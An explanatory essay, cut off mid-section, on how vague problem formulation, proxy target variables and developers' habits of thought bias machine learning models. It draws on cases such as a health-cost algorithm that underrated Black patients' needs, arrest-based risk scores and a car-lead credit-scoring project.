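# How Vague Questions and Developers' Prejudices Bias Machine Learning Systems

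## What bias means here, and how a question becomes a model

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use the resulting models to rank people or sort them into groups. A model can treat some of those people worse than others for no good reason, often partly because of decisions developers made before the computer processed any data. (Developers here are all the people who frame, build or test a model, including managers and subject experts.) Developers have to turn a practical aim into a question with a recorded answer. If the aim is vague, they can fill in the details from habit, from whatever data is available, or from a prejudice about the people concerned.

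### One request, two models

Suppose a manager at a furniture chain asks for a model that finds "good employees" among job applicants, and two teams work on the request separately.

They start with the question. "Good" is a construct, something one wants to know but cannot observe directly. One team decides that a good employee sells a lot, while the other decides that a good employee stays, because the chain spends heavily on training people who then quit. Researchers use the term "problem formulation" for this step of turning a practical goal into a question that a model can learn to answer.

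Each team then picks a target variable, the recorded quantity that the model will predict. The sales team uses first-year sales from the tills, and the retention team uses whether a person left within twelve months. Both are proxies, recorded quantities that stand in for an unrecorded one, the construct. A proxy's construct validity is the degree to which it measures that construct. Till records omit the help an employee gives colleagues in closing their sales. Under the retention measure, a mediocre worker who stayed for twelve months because he had no other offers counts as a success.

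The teams also choose different input variables, the pieces of information from which the model makes its prediction. The sales team uses qualifications and previous jobs, and the retention team adds the distance from home to shop, on the theory that long commutes wear people out. Their data differ too. The sales team keeps only employees who completed a full year, because part-years would distort the sales figures. This excludes anyone who quit before then, and the retention team needs those people in its data.

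Developers next choose the labels, the answers attached to the training examples. They have to decide whether "good" means the top quarter of sellers and, if so, whether that is a quarter of each shop or of the whole chain. A chain-wide cut-off favours people who work in busy shops. They also have to decide whether a student who leaves for university in September counts as having quit. Even targets that look settled involve such choices. As Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues point out in *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023), lenders have to decide how many months of missed payments amount to "default".

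Finally, each team tests its model. One compares predicted with actual sales for last year's hires, and the other counts how many of last year's departures its model predicted. Both models may pass, but the manager couldn't learn from either test which team had the better idea of a good employee.

A complete set of such choices is a specification, and neither team's specification is foolish. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, the information scientist Solon Barocas and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, that employers can usually define "good" in many ways about which reasonable people will disagree. They added that each definition may fall more or less heavily on particular groups. The difference is sometimes obvious in advance, but often it isn't.

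Watson-Daniels and her co-authors developed a way to measure how much the choice of target matters when a model ranks people and only the top κ receive something, where κ is the number of places. They begin with one target and its best-fitting model, h₀. They then consider every model h whose error, or loss, is nearly as low, so that L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε for some small tolerance ε. A person is "flippable" if at least one of these models would move that person into or out of the top κ. The share of flippable people shows how far the outcome depends on an almost arbitrary choice among good models. The same reasoning extends to models for several plausible targets, and to combinations of them. On a healthcare dataset, the researchers found that the choice of target could produce considerably more variation than the choice among near-equal models for a single target. This is only one dataset, but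 it suggests that teams may be wrong to spend much more time on algorithms than on choosing the target.

Two plausible targets for a model can favour different groups, as the personnel records of one large retail chain show. *Data and Code for "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2025) covers 29,809 of the chain's management-track employees, using records from 2011 to 2015. Supervisors gave women higher ratings than men for performance but substantially lower ratings for "potential". An earlier version of the study, which Somers reported for MIT's business school, found an 8.3% gap in potential ratings and found that women were 14% less likely to be promoted. The potential ratings account for about half of the promotion gap, and they were poor forecasts, since the women went on to outperform their male colleagues. The study did not train a model, but one trained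 to predict the performance ratings would tend to favour women, and one trained to predict the potential ratings would tend to favour men, provided the inputs carried some trace of gender.

### Three senses of bias

People use the word "bias" for several faults in machine learning models, and arguments about it often go wrong because the speakers mean different faults.

In statistics, bias is systematic error. Random errors average out over many measurements, while biased measurements err consistently in the same direction. The term implies no moral judgment, and bias is always relative to a reference value. A model that perfectly reproduces the retail chain's potential ratings has no statistical bias relative to those ratings, but a lot relative to how well people later performed.

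In ordinary and legal speech, bias usually means an unjustified disadvantage to some group. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) gives a definition for computing that is still useful, in which a system is biased if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly against certain people in favour of others. A systematic error with no unfair outcome does not count as bias under this definition, and neither does a one-off injustice.

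In psychology, a cognitive bias is a systematic error in human judgement, such as looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

Any of these can occur alone. If the sales team's model overestimates every applicant's sales by a tenth, it has a statistical bias, but the ranking is unchanged and no applicant loses a job because of it. If the chain's stockrooms are all up a flight of stairs, employees who use wheelchairs may tend to leave early, and the retention model may predict this with perfect accuracy. If the chain then turns wheelchair users away, it disadvantages them unjustifiably, because it built the stairs. And a developer who chooses a method purely because she knows it well has made a lapse of judgement, even if the method happens to be the best one.

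Waters and Honenberger discuss that lucky developer in *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025). They define bias very broadly, as any departure from a standard of symmetry, and conclude that many biases are harmless. They consider a bias a problem when it represents the world wrongly, treats people unfairly, or violates an ideal of how one ought to proceed. The developer has done the last of these. Although she was lucky, they find her habit worrying because it will probably reduce accuracy over many different tasks.

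"Bias" also has a harmless technical meaning in machine learning. Infinitely many formulas fit any finite set of examples, and most only memorise the examples, so a learning method must prefer some kinds of formula over others. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this preference "bias" in 1980, and no method works without it. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch surveyed the term's various uses in *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020). They concluded that bias in the process of building a model may or may not produce a biased model, and that its influence is sometimes good. Evidence that a developer held a biased belief therefore does not establish whether the belief changed the model.

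### Where bias comes from

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts bias by origin into three categories in its voluntary guidance, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022).

Systemic bias comes from institutional procedures and practices that favour some groups over others. A majority following existing rules can produce it without conscious prejudice, as with the stockroom stairs. Statistical and computational bias comes from errors in data and algorithms, typically a sample that does not represent the population. It can also arise without prejudice. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts individuals and groups use to make judgements.

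These categories describe sources of bias, while the three senses describe faults, so the two lists do not match one for one. A single fault can have several sources. When a supervisor at the retail chain underrated a woman's potential, the supervisor may have relied on a stereotype, which is human bias (stereotyping is one of two mechanisms that Benson and colleagues propose), and the promotion procedure may have given the rating so much weight because of systemic bias. Once a developer uses the ratings as labels, the underrating becomes a measurement error in a dataset. Schwartz and colleagues argue that most efforts to correct bias address computational bias and overlook human and systemic bias. They place the framing of the problem in a "pre-design" stage, when people also decide whether the problem calls for AI at all, and they consider who holds power over those decisions to be central.

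### Prejudice and habits of thought

A prejudice is a prejudgement about a group of people, held knowingly or not. Google's online course on machine learning gives the example of two developers who are training a model to screen résumés and are predisposed to think that applicants from their own computer-science academy are better qualified. They might act on this by making the academy an input variable, or by marking its graduates as "good" when they label old résumés.

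Cognitive biases are more general, since they need not concern people. Psychologists have catalogued more than 180, according to a count cited in *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (Vakali and Tantalaki, 2024). A few are directly relevant to modelling.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that support what one already believes. In a classic experiment, people trying to discover a rule behind triples of numbers kept proposing triples that fitted their guess and seldom tried one that might refute it. Google's course illustrates how this bias can affect a model with a developer who had a bad encounter with a toy poodle in childhood and now wants to predict aggression in dogs. He unconsciously drops the features that show small dogs to be docile. In a variant that the course calls experimenter's bias, his first model rates most toy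 poodles as fairly docile, and he keeps retraining it until its predictions match his belief.

Anchoring is the tendency to adjust too little from an initial figure, even when that figure is irrelevant. If the furniture chain's old paper questionnaire had a pass mark of 60, a team building a new model with a new scoring scale might try cut-offs of 58 and 62 and never ask whether 40 would work better.

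Availability is the habit of giving most weight to whatever comes to mind easily. Waters and Honenberger describe someone who hands an image-recognition problem to the language model he regularly uses for translation, although a classifier trained on labelled images would be more accurate.

The habit of measuring what is easy to measure is called the streetlight effect or the McNamara fallacy. The streetlight effect is searching only where searching is easiest, and is named after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp post. The McNamara fallacy is the belief that quantitative information is worth more than any other kind. The furniture chain's sales team may have fallen for both. The tills log every sale but nothing logs the help colleagues give each other, so a "good employee" becomes someone with high till receipts. Vakali and Tantalaki treat the streetlight effect as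 a form of availability bias. Their example is researchers who assume that plentiful material from the internet depicts the world accurately.

These habits overlap. Vakali and Tantalaki, for example, trace confirmation bias both to anchoring and to the emotional comfort of consistent beliefs. They linked mental shortcuts to faulty models by reasoning from existing literature. The poodle and academy examples illustrate how a belief could get into a model, but experiments are needed to find out whether this happens often enough to matter.

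### Four outcomes of a yes/no prediction

Judging whether a model harms a group requires counting its mistakes, and there is more than one way to do that. For example, the retention team's model flags applicants who are likely to leave within a year. To test it, the chain hires 1,000 applicants without looking at the flags and waits to see who leaves.

| | Left within a year | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
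| Flagged | 150 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 700 (true negatives) | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a person the model flags who doesn't have the condition it is meant to detect, in this case leaving early. The false positive rate is the share of people who stayed whom the model flagged (100 of 800, or 12.5%). This is the relevant rate for a loyal applicant who wants to know her chance of being turned away by mistake. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong (100 of 250, or 40%), which is the relevant rate for a recruiter with a list of flagged names.

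The false discovery rate can change a lot while the false positive rate stays the same. Suppose that in another region only 40 of 1,000 hires leave within a year, and that the model still catches three-quarters of the leavers and wrongly flags 12.5% of the stayers. It then flags 30 people who leave and 120 who stay. The false positive rate is still 12.5%, but the false discovery rate has doubled to 80%. The same can happen with two groups of people within one region, so a developer can correctly report equal error rates for both groups by one measure while a critic correctly reports a wide gap by the other.

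### Origins of the idea

Concern about fairness in computing predates the current wave of machine learning. An entry in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, traces it to 1980s research on the social effects of automation, alongside early technical attempts to quantify fairness. In 1987 the psychologists Charles Huff and Joel Cooper showed that designers of educational software sometimes unknowingly produced programs that suited boys better than girls.

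In a 1996 article, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave the first widely used framework for bias in computer systems, which classifies bias by when it arises. Preexisting bias exists in society, in an organisation, or in the personal views of a designer or client before anyone builds the system. Technical bias arises in the design, for instance when designers put numbers on qualities or cut a continuous scale into categories, as both furniture teams did with "good". Emergent bias appears only in use, often because the users or their values have changed. Friedman and colleagues gave the example of American educational software that rewards competitive play, which disadvantages students from more cooperative cultures.

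Those systems followed rules that people had written. In machine learning, the rules come from past data. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) argued that a model can therefore inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers. In testimony a year later, they also considered employers who might deliberately use such a model to hide discrimination. They thought this possible but less pressing, because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a consciously prejudiced employer would gain little from an expensive way to hide it, and because unintended discrimination is probably far more common and easier to overlook.

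## What happens when a model predicts the wrong thing accurately

Unintended discrimination is easy to overlook partly because a model that discriminates can pass every test its developers run. Like the furniture chain's two teams, developers can usually test a model only against the target they chose.

### Construct, target and model

Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) give a useful notation for this situation in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*. Y* is the construct, which nobody has observed, and U is the set of recorded outcomes, such as sales, absences and leaving dates. Developers choose a rule, g, to build the target variable from these outcomes, Y = g(U). The rule may be as simple as "take first-year sales". Developers then train a model, f, to predict Y from the input variables, X.

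Developers can fit f to some past cases and test it on others, because they have both X and Y for each case. They can't do the same for g, because they have no values of Y*. Guo and colleagues therefore leave judging g to people who know the subject.

If Y* and Y are on the same scale, the error that matters for any one person is

Y* − f(X) = (Y* − Y) + (Y − f(X)).

An ordinary test measures only Y − f(X). More data and better algorithms can shrink this difference towards zero, but they don't change Y* − Y. If Y* − Y averages out to zero in every group, it mostly adds noise. If it is usually positive for one group, the model will underrate that group, and predicting Y more accurately won't help.

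Many tests of fairness also cannot detect a bias in Y. Equalised odds requires that people with the same actual Y have the same chance of a correct prediction, whatever their group. Calibration requires that people with the same prediction have the same Y on average, whatever their group. Both use Y as the standard, and Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that neither forbids a model from preserving a bias already in Y. Demographic parity does not use Y, since it requires only that each group receive a given prediction equally often. It can reveal a gap between groups, but not whether the groups differ in Y*.

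### A worked example

Suppose health need is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in two groups of equal size. The health system spends 1.0 per unit of need on people in group A but only 0.8 on people in group B, perhaps because they live further from its clinics. Developers cannot observe need, so they train a model to predict spending. A care programme then admits anyone whose predicted spending is 72 or more.

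Suppose the model predicts spending perfectly. In group A, spending reaches 72 when need reaches 72, so the programme takes 28% of the group. In group B, spending doesn't reach 72 until need reaches 90 (0.8 × 90 = 72), so the programme takes 10%. The 18% of group B with need between 72 and 90 get no help, although the programme would take anyone in group A with the same need.

To find the problem, somebody would have to compare the need of people with equal scores. At any given score, a person in group B has 25% more need than a person in group A. Comparing the scores with spending would not reveal this, because the model predicts spending without error in both groups. Its false positive and false discovery rates are therefore zero in both, and its calibration is perfect.

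A less accurate model would be better at selecting people by need. Suppose the developers removed all information about group membership from the inputs and kept only medical facts that determine a person's need. The best available prediction of spending would then be 0.9 per unit of need for everyone. This model would overestimate spending in group B and underestimate it in group A, so a team comparing test results would reject it. But it would rank people exactly by need and admit the same share of each group, the 20% with a need of 80 or more.

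### The care-management algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern in a commercial product that affected millions of American patients. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose people for "high-risk care management", which gives patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Because this help is expensive, health systems want to give it to those who need it most.

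The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, to score each patient. Its developers left race out of the inputs. They trained it to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, so the score was a forecast of cost, but hospitals read it as a measure of health need. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

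Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm closely, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this algorithm's inputs and scores, along with the patients' later outcomes. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They tested whether Black and White patients with the same score, R, had the same average health, H, or E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]. They measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions.

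Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, about 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Blood tests and other clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

When the researchers compared patients' costs instead of their health, the bias almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the algorithm was predicting cost about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer specialist visits and planned hospital procedures, and more emergency visits and dialysis. All of these patients had insurance, so the researchers considered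 other possible explanations, including barriers such as transport, work and child care, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors.

To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated a programme in which healthier White patients just above the cut-off gave up their places to sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This much-quoted figure depends on information about everyone's actual health that no programme has in advance. For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, varying only the target. The table gives the results for the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

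| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others. A hospital comparing them on predictive performance could have justified choosing any of the three. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row of the table to the last.

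Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The study's main weakness is that its count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition is counted only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people with poor access to care probably have more illness than their records show. That would make the true gap larger, and the clinical measurements independently support its direction. The result also held beyond one hospital. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the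 manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The developers did not need to be prejudiced for this to happen. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money. The choice was also conventional. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms of this kind by how accurately they predicted cost. Prejudice may still have contributed earlier, through the way doctors treated Black patients, and the spending records would have carried its effects into the model.

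### Health risk scores since 2019

On the day the study appeared in print, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm as Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company replied that the study had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The reply was accurate about Y but did not address the regulators' complaint, which concerned Y*.

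The researchers said at the time that they were working, unpaid, with the manufacturer, Optum, on a better prediction target for a future version. It is unclear whether Optum released that version.

California has gone furthest in replacing the target. Its Department of Health Care Services, which runs the state's public insurance for people on low incomes, Medi-Cal, describes a new algorithm in its *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025). Ten models, five for adults and five for children, predict adverse events in physical and behavioural health, underuse of each kind of care, and social risks such as losing one's housing. The underuse models identify people likely to go without care they are known to need, for example because they have had no follow-up after an emergency visit. A cost model would tend to score such people as low risk. In the first version,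 underuse was among the most common reasons for placing an adult in the highest tier.

The results are respectable but modest. Of the adults who went on to have one of the predicted outcomes, 23% were in the highest tier. Somewhat more than half of the adults in that tier had such an outcome. The models rely on insurance claims, so they can miss needs that no doctor has recorded. As of July 2025, the state had not decided whether to make the algorithm official policy.

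Cost is still a common yardstick elsewhere. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported on an AI risk model that outperformed CMS-HCC, the formula Medicare uses to adjust its payments to insurers. Part of the evidence was that the model's high-risk members cost an average of $31,078 a year, compared with $22,219 for the formula's high-risk group. An industry article in HIT Consultant (2026) recommends projected cost as "a practical proxy for clinical severity", on the grounds that the two are strongly correlated. But Obermeyer and colleagues also found a strong correlation, and there was still a large gap between groups.

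The outlook for outside pressure is mixed at best. Runquist (2026) warns in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that American health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building ways to detect inequity, while the federal government narrows its requirements.

### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

American courts use risk assessment instruments to estimate whether a person will commit another crime (Y*). Many crimes never come to light, so developers generally train these instruments on re-arrest (Y).

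Whether unequal policing distorts the prediction depends on where the inequality lies. Leaving aside arrests of innocent people, and supposing that a re-offender commits one new crime,

P(re-arrest) = P(re-offence) × P(arrest | offence).

If the police catch 30% of offenders in every group, re-arrest understates re-offending by the same factor in each. A court can still use the score to tell which defendants are riskier, although it would be wrong to read the score as the probability of a crime. But suppose the police catch 60% of offenders in one neighbourhood and 30% in another. If one person from each neighbourhood has a 40% chance of re-offending, their re-arrest probabilities are 24% and 12%, and an accurate model will rate the first as twice as risky as the second.

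Unequal policing distorts scores most for people who offend only occasionally. If each of n crimes independently carries a probability a of arrest, the chance of at least one arrest is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. When a is 20% for one group and 10% for another, people in the first group are twice as likely to be arrested after a single crime, but after 20 crimes the chances are 99% and 88%. Wrongful arrests add to the distortion because they produce re-arrests among people who did nothing.

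*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) cites ample evidence that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, particularly for drug and traffic offences, which police find largely by looking for them. It also reports that the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes varies with the characteristics of the offence, including the offender's race. Training a model to predict only arrests for violent crime therefore doesn't guarantee that its target measures offending equally well across racial groups.

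Unequal policing can also affect the inputs, since these instruments rely on a person's record. Suppose police make arrests for 20% of the offences in group A and 10% of those in group B. Dividing arrests by the arrest rate gives an estimate of 10 offences for someone in A with two past arrests, and 20 for someone in B with the same number. A fairness check that compares people with equal arrest records would treat these two people as alike.

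*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) applies this reasoning to people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. When the researchers compared people with similar arrest histories, the racial bias in risk scores looked relatively modest. They argue that such comparisons can match people with quite different levels of offending, so they used national surveys of crime victims and drug use to estimate arrest rates by age, gender and race. They then used those rates to estimate the number of unobserved crimes. This method lets them study the gap between Y and Y*, but any error in the estimated arrest rates carries over into the estimated number of crimes.

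In the best-known dispute over such scores, the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a risk score made by the company Northpointe, of racial discrimination because it violated equalised odds. Northpointe replied that the score was calibrated. As Loftus and colleagues explain, a score generally cannot satisfy both conditions when recorded re-offending rates differ between groups. Both sides judged the score against recorded re-offending, so neither test could show whether the records themselves were uneven.

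Sometimes the user does want to predict re-arrest. A county estimating how many jail beds it will need next year should predict arrests, including those that result from heavy policing. The same model would mislead a judge who wanted to know how dangerous a defendant was.

### Outcomes under past practice

In each case so far, the target was a different kind of thing from the construct, either money instead of illness or arrests instead of crimes. The philosopher of science Eran Tal argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) that the two can differ even when they are the same kind of thing and the records contain no mistakes. He calls this target specification bias, a mismatch between how decision-makers define the target and how the labels represent it.

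His main example dates from 1995, when Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was whether the patient died. Caruana's neural network predicted this well, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. But another algorithm, trained on the same data, produced a readable rule that asthma *lowered* a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors told the team the likely reason was that hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that relied on the model to decide admissions would have sent these patients home.

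The labels accurately recorded who died under the care they received, but the doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if all patients received the same care. If O(i) is the outcome a patient would have under treatment i, the doctors needed P(O(i) | X), but the model estimated P(O | X). Suppose asthmatic patients receive intensive care and 5% of them die, though 20% would die under ordinary care. Other patients receive ordinary care, and 10% of them die. The model ranks asthmatic patients as safer than the others, even though they would be in more danger under ordinary care.

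More records from the same hospital would only confirm the 5%. Tal points out that more accurate labels would not help either, nor would a general-purpose fairness rule that equalised error rates between groups. The bias can arise from good medicine, as it did here, or from injustice. In the United States, doctors typically diagnose skin cancer later in Black patients. Even perfectly accurate biopsy results therefore reflect who got a biopsy and when, whereas a doctor deciding whom to test wants to know what a timely biopsy would show.

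Tal's remedy comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can produce. Metrologists therefore don't treat any clock as perfectly accurate. They vary conditions such as the density of the atoms, calculate what the clock would have done under ideal conditions, and report the remaining uncertainty. Tal wants developers of medical models to similarly state what should be held equal, investigate how actual practice departed from it, and report accuracy relative to the defined target with a margin of uncertainty.

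Tal argues that a model can reproduce accurate labels without accurately predicting what people want to know. He is answering the objection that machine learning is only meant to find patterns in the world as it is, so a model that reproduces accurate labels is accurate. His reply is persuasive when a prediction will guide an intervention, because the intervention changes the conditions that produced the labels. It is less persuasive when those conditions will stay the same. For example, a hospital manager forecasting next month's deaths under existing practice can use Caruana's labels as they are.

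A harder problem is that data alone can't show what would have happened. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, note that many different causal models could have produced the same dataset, so developers need experiments or expert knowledge to choose between them. If a hospital gives every asthmatic patient intensive care, it has no cases without it from which to estimate the 20%, and withholding that care to find out would be unethical. People may also disagree about what to hold equal. Tal accepts this, and recommends consulting patients, doctors, administrators and insurers about the aim of the prediction. The estimate will still depend partly on judgement, as the original choice of label did, but Tal's procedure at least lets others see and dispute that judgement.

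### Finding a better target

The problem doesn't arise when the recorded quantity is what the user wants to know, as when an insurer sets a budget or a county plans its jail beds. This is rarely true of targets used to guide help or punishment. Even the count of chronic conditions doesn't measure what matters most for the care programme, which is how much each patient would *benefit* from it. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a question about cause and effect, which health systems avoid by assuming that the sickest patients will benefit most. But a patient with six well-controlled conditions might gain less than one with two neglected ones.

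It is still possible to show that one imperfect target is better than another. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied the idea of construct validity to computational systems for this purpose. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, summarises several of the components they distinguish, and applying these to medical spending shows where it fails as a measure of need:

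- **Content validity** is whether the measure covers all relevant aspects of the construct. Spending leaves out any need that went untreated.
- **Convergent validity** is whether it agrees with other measures of the same construct. Spending does rise with illness, so it passes for patients as a whole, but at equal spending Black patients are sicker.
- **Discriminant validity** concerns whether the measure is also picking up something else. Spending also reflects access to care.
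- **Predictive validity** is whether it predicts related outcomes that people can observe. The cost model found fewer of the patients with active chronic conditions than the model trained on those conditions did.
- **Hypothesis validity** is whether it fits what is already known about the construct. Missing needed treatment does not make people healthier, but it can make them cheaper.

Comparison with other measures is the most practical of these, because it partly makes up for the lack of Y*. Developers can take a second measure, Z, whose errors have different causes from those of Y, and check whether people with equal scores have equal Z in every group. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with diagnoses and then with blood tests, which depend less on a doctor's opinion. But if Y and Z share a flaw, they may agree and both be wrong. A model of crime trained on arrests would look sound when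 checked against convictions, because both depend on police decisions.

Researchers have begun to automate parts of this comparison. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a method for picking out the least biased of the three targets in the table above, using records of only 1,024 patients. People still have to list the candidate targets, and the list won't include a target that nobody thought to record.

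The most relevant target may also be the hardest to predict. Guo and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors would most like a warning 12 hours before it begins, but the signs may then be too faint for the model to be reliable. A warning six or three hours ahead is less relevant, but it may save more lives if doctors can trust it. Accuracy is therefore a legitimate reason to choose a less relevant target, provided that a subject expert has checked how much relevance is lost.

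## How developers settle on what to predict

Developers usually begin with a request as vague as the furniture chain's "good employees", rather than with a list of candidate targets they can compare, as the sepsis example assumes. They often learn what they can predict only after weeks of meetings, missing data and failed models. Researchers have studied this process by joining a team at work, interviewing developers about past projects, and running an experiment in which people choose a target.

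### From better leads to credit scores

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe a project at an American e-commerce and media company. One of them worked in the company's data science team for six months in 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews with data scientists, analysts, managers and executives. The project concerned a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which sells "leads" to car dealers. A lead is the contact and financial details of someone who wants to buy a car on credit but has a poor credit score or a short credit history.

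CarCorp's project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. His colleagues disagreed about what quality meant. Some looked at a person's salary, and others at whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the dealer could arrange a loan for the person. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the question became which dealer was most likely to finance which person.

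The first obstacle was missing data. CarCorp handled nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, because they had little to gain from it. The data scientists said they couldn't match people to dealers without records of these decisions, and urged the company to start collecting them. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict from the data they already had.

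The team turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. The law didn't let CarCorp obtain a person's exact score from a credit bureau without consent, and people had no reason to consent, since CarCorp doesn't lend money. It did have approximate scores, such as 476–525, for about a tenth of its leads. These ranges improved its forecasts of who would get a loan, so the team switched from predicting dealers' decisions to predicting the other leads' credit scores.

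The team made the next change for convenience. The score ranges came from several firms and overlapped. For example, one firm used 476–525 and another used 451–500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts offered a shortcut. Market research and industry lore suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan. If only that threshold mattered, the team could ignore most of the overlaps and predict only whether a person's score was above 500.

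Even this target failed, because many leads fell in the 476–525 range, which straddles the threshold, and the models could sort them only slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax statistics for each postcode area didn't help. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but the team couldn't find out whether it would help without buying it, and decided not to buy it. The company halted the project two months later.

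Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. A credit score stood for a dealer's decision, which stood for whether a person could get a loan, which stood for the quality of the lead. Each link was sensible, but the errors accumulate. Suppose the relationships are linear, each quantity depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, and neighbouring quantities have a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between credit score and lead quality would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Developers who checked one link at a time could approve all three and still end up far from their original aim.

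The two main targets would also have treated people differently. If someone with a score of 480 lived near a dealer with a record of lending to people like her, a model trained on dealers' decisions would send her details to that dealer, while a model built around the 500 threshold wouldn't send them to anyone. But a model trained on dealers' decisions would also learn their prejudices. If a dealer had been turning down creditworthy people from one neighbourhood, that model would stop sending them to him, whereas the threshold model would continue. Passi and Barocas don't call either target fairer. Which is fairer depends on whether one cares more about giving each person the best chance of a loan or about countering dealers' existing biases.

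The team never explicitly debated this. Passi and Barocas found that business needs, available data and cost shaped the question far more than anyone's moral commitments did. This suggests that a target can be skewed without a prejudiced developer, but the evidence comes from one project, which the researchers chose because the work of formulating the problem was especially visible in it. They report similar dynamics in several others. Since CarCorp never had a working model, nobody could measure its effect on any group.

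CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted guide to running data projects, has teams turn a business goal into a data question in the first phase, although it also tells them to move back and forth between phases. At CarCorp the question kept changing until the project ended, so a reviewer who examined it only at the start would have approved or rejected a plan to match people with dealers and never seen the 500 threshold. By the end, even the staff had partly lost sight of the original question. One business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one person with bad credit from another, given the many possible reasons for it, from gambling to divorce. That helps explain why the team couldn't predict credit scores, but it has little to do with what makes a good lead.

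### What developers weigh against validity

CarCorp's improvisation was not unusual. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight from education and seven from healthcare, about how they had chosen targets in past projects. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is at hand. Social scientists traditionally define a construct, design a way to measure it, and then collect data. The data scientists usually had to start from data already collected for another purpose.

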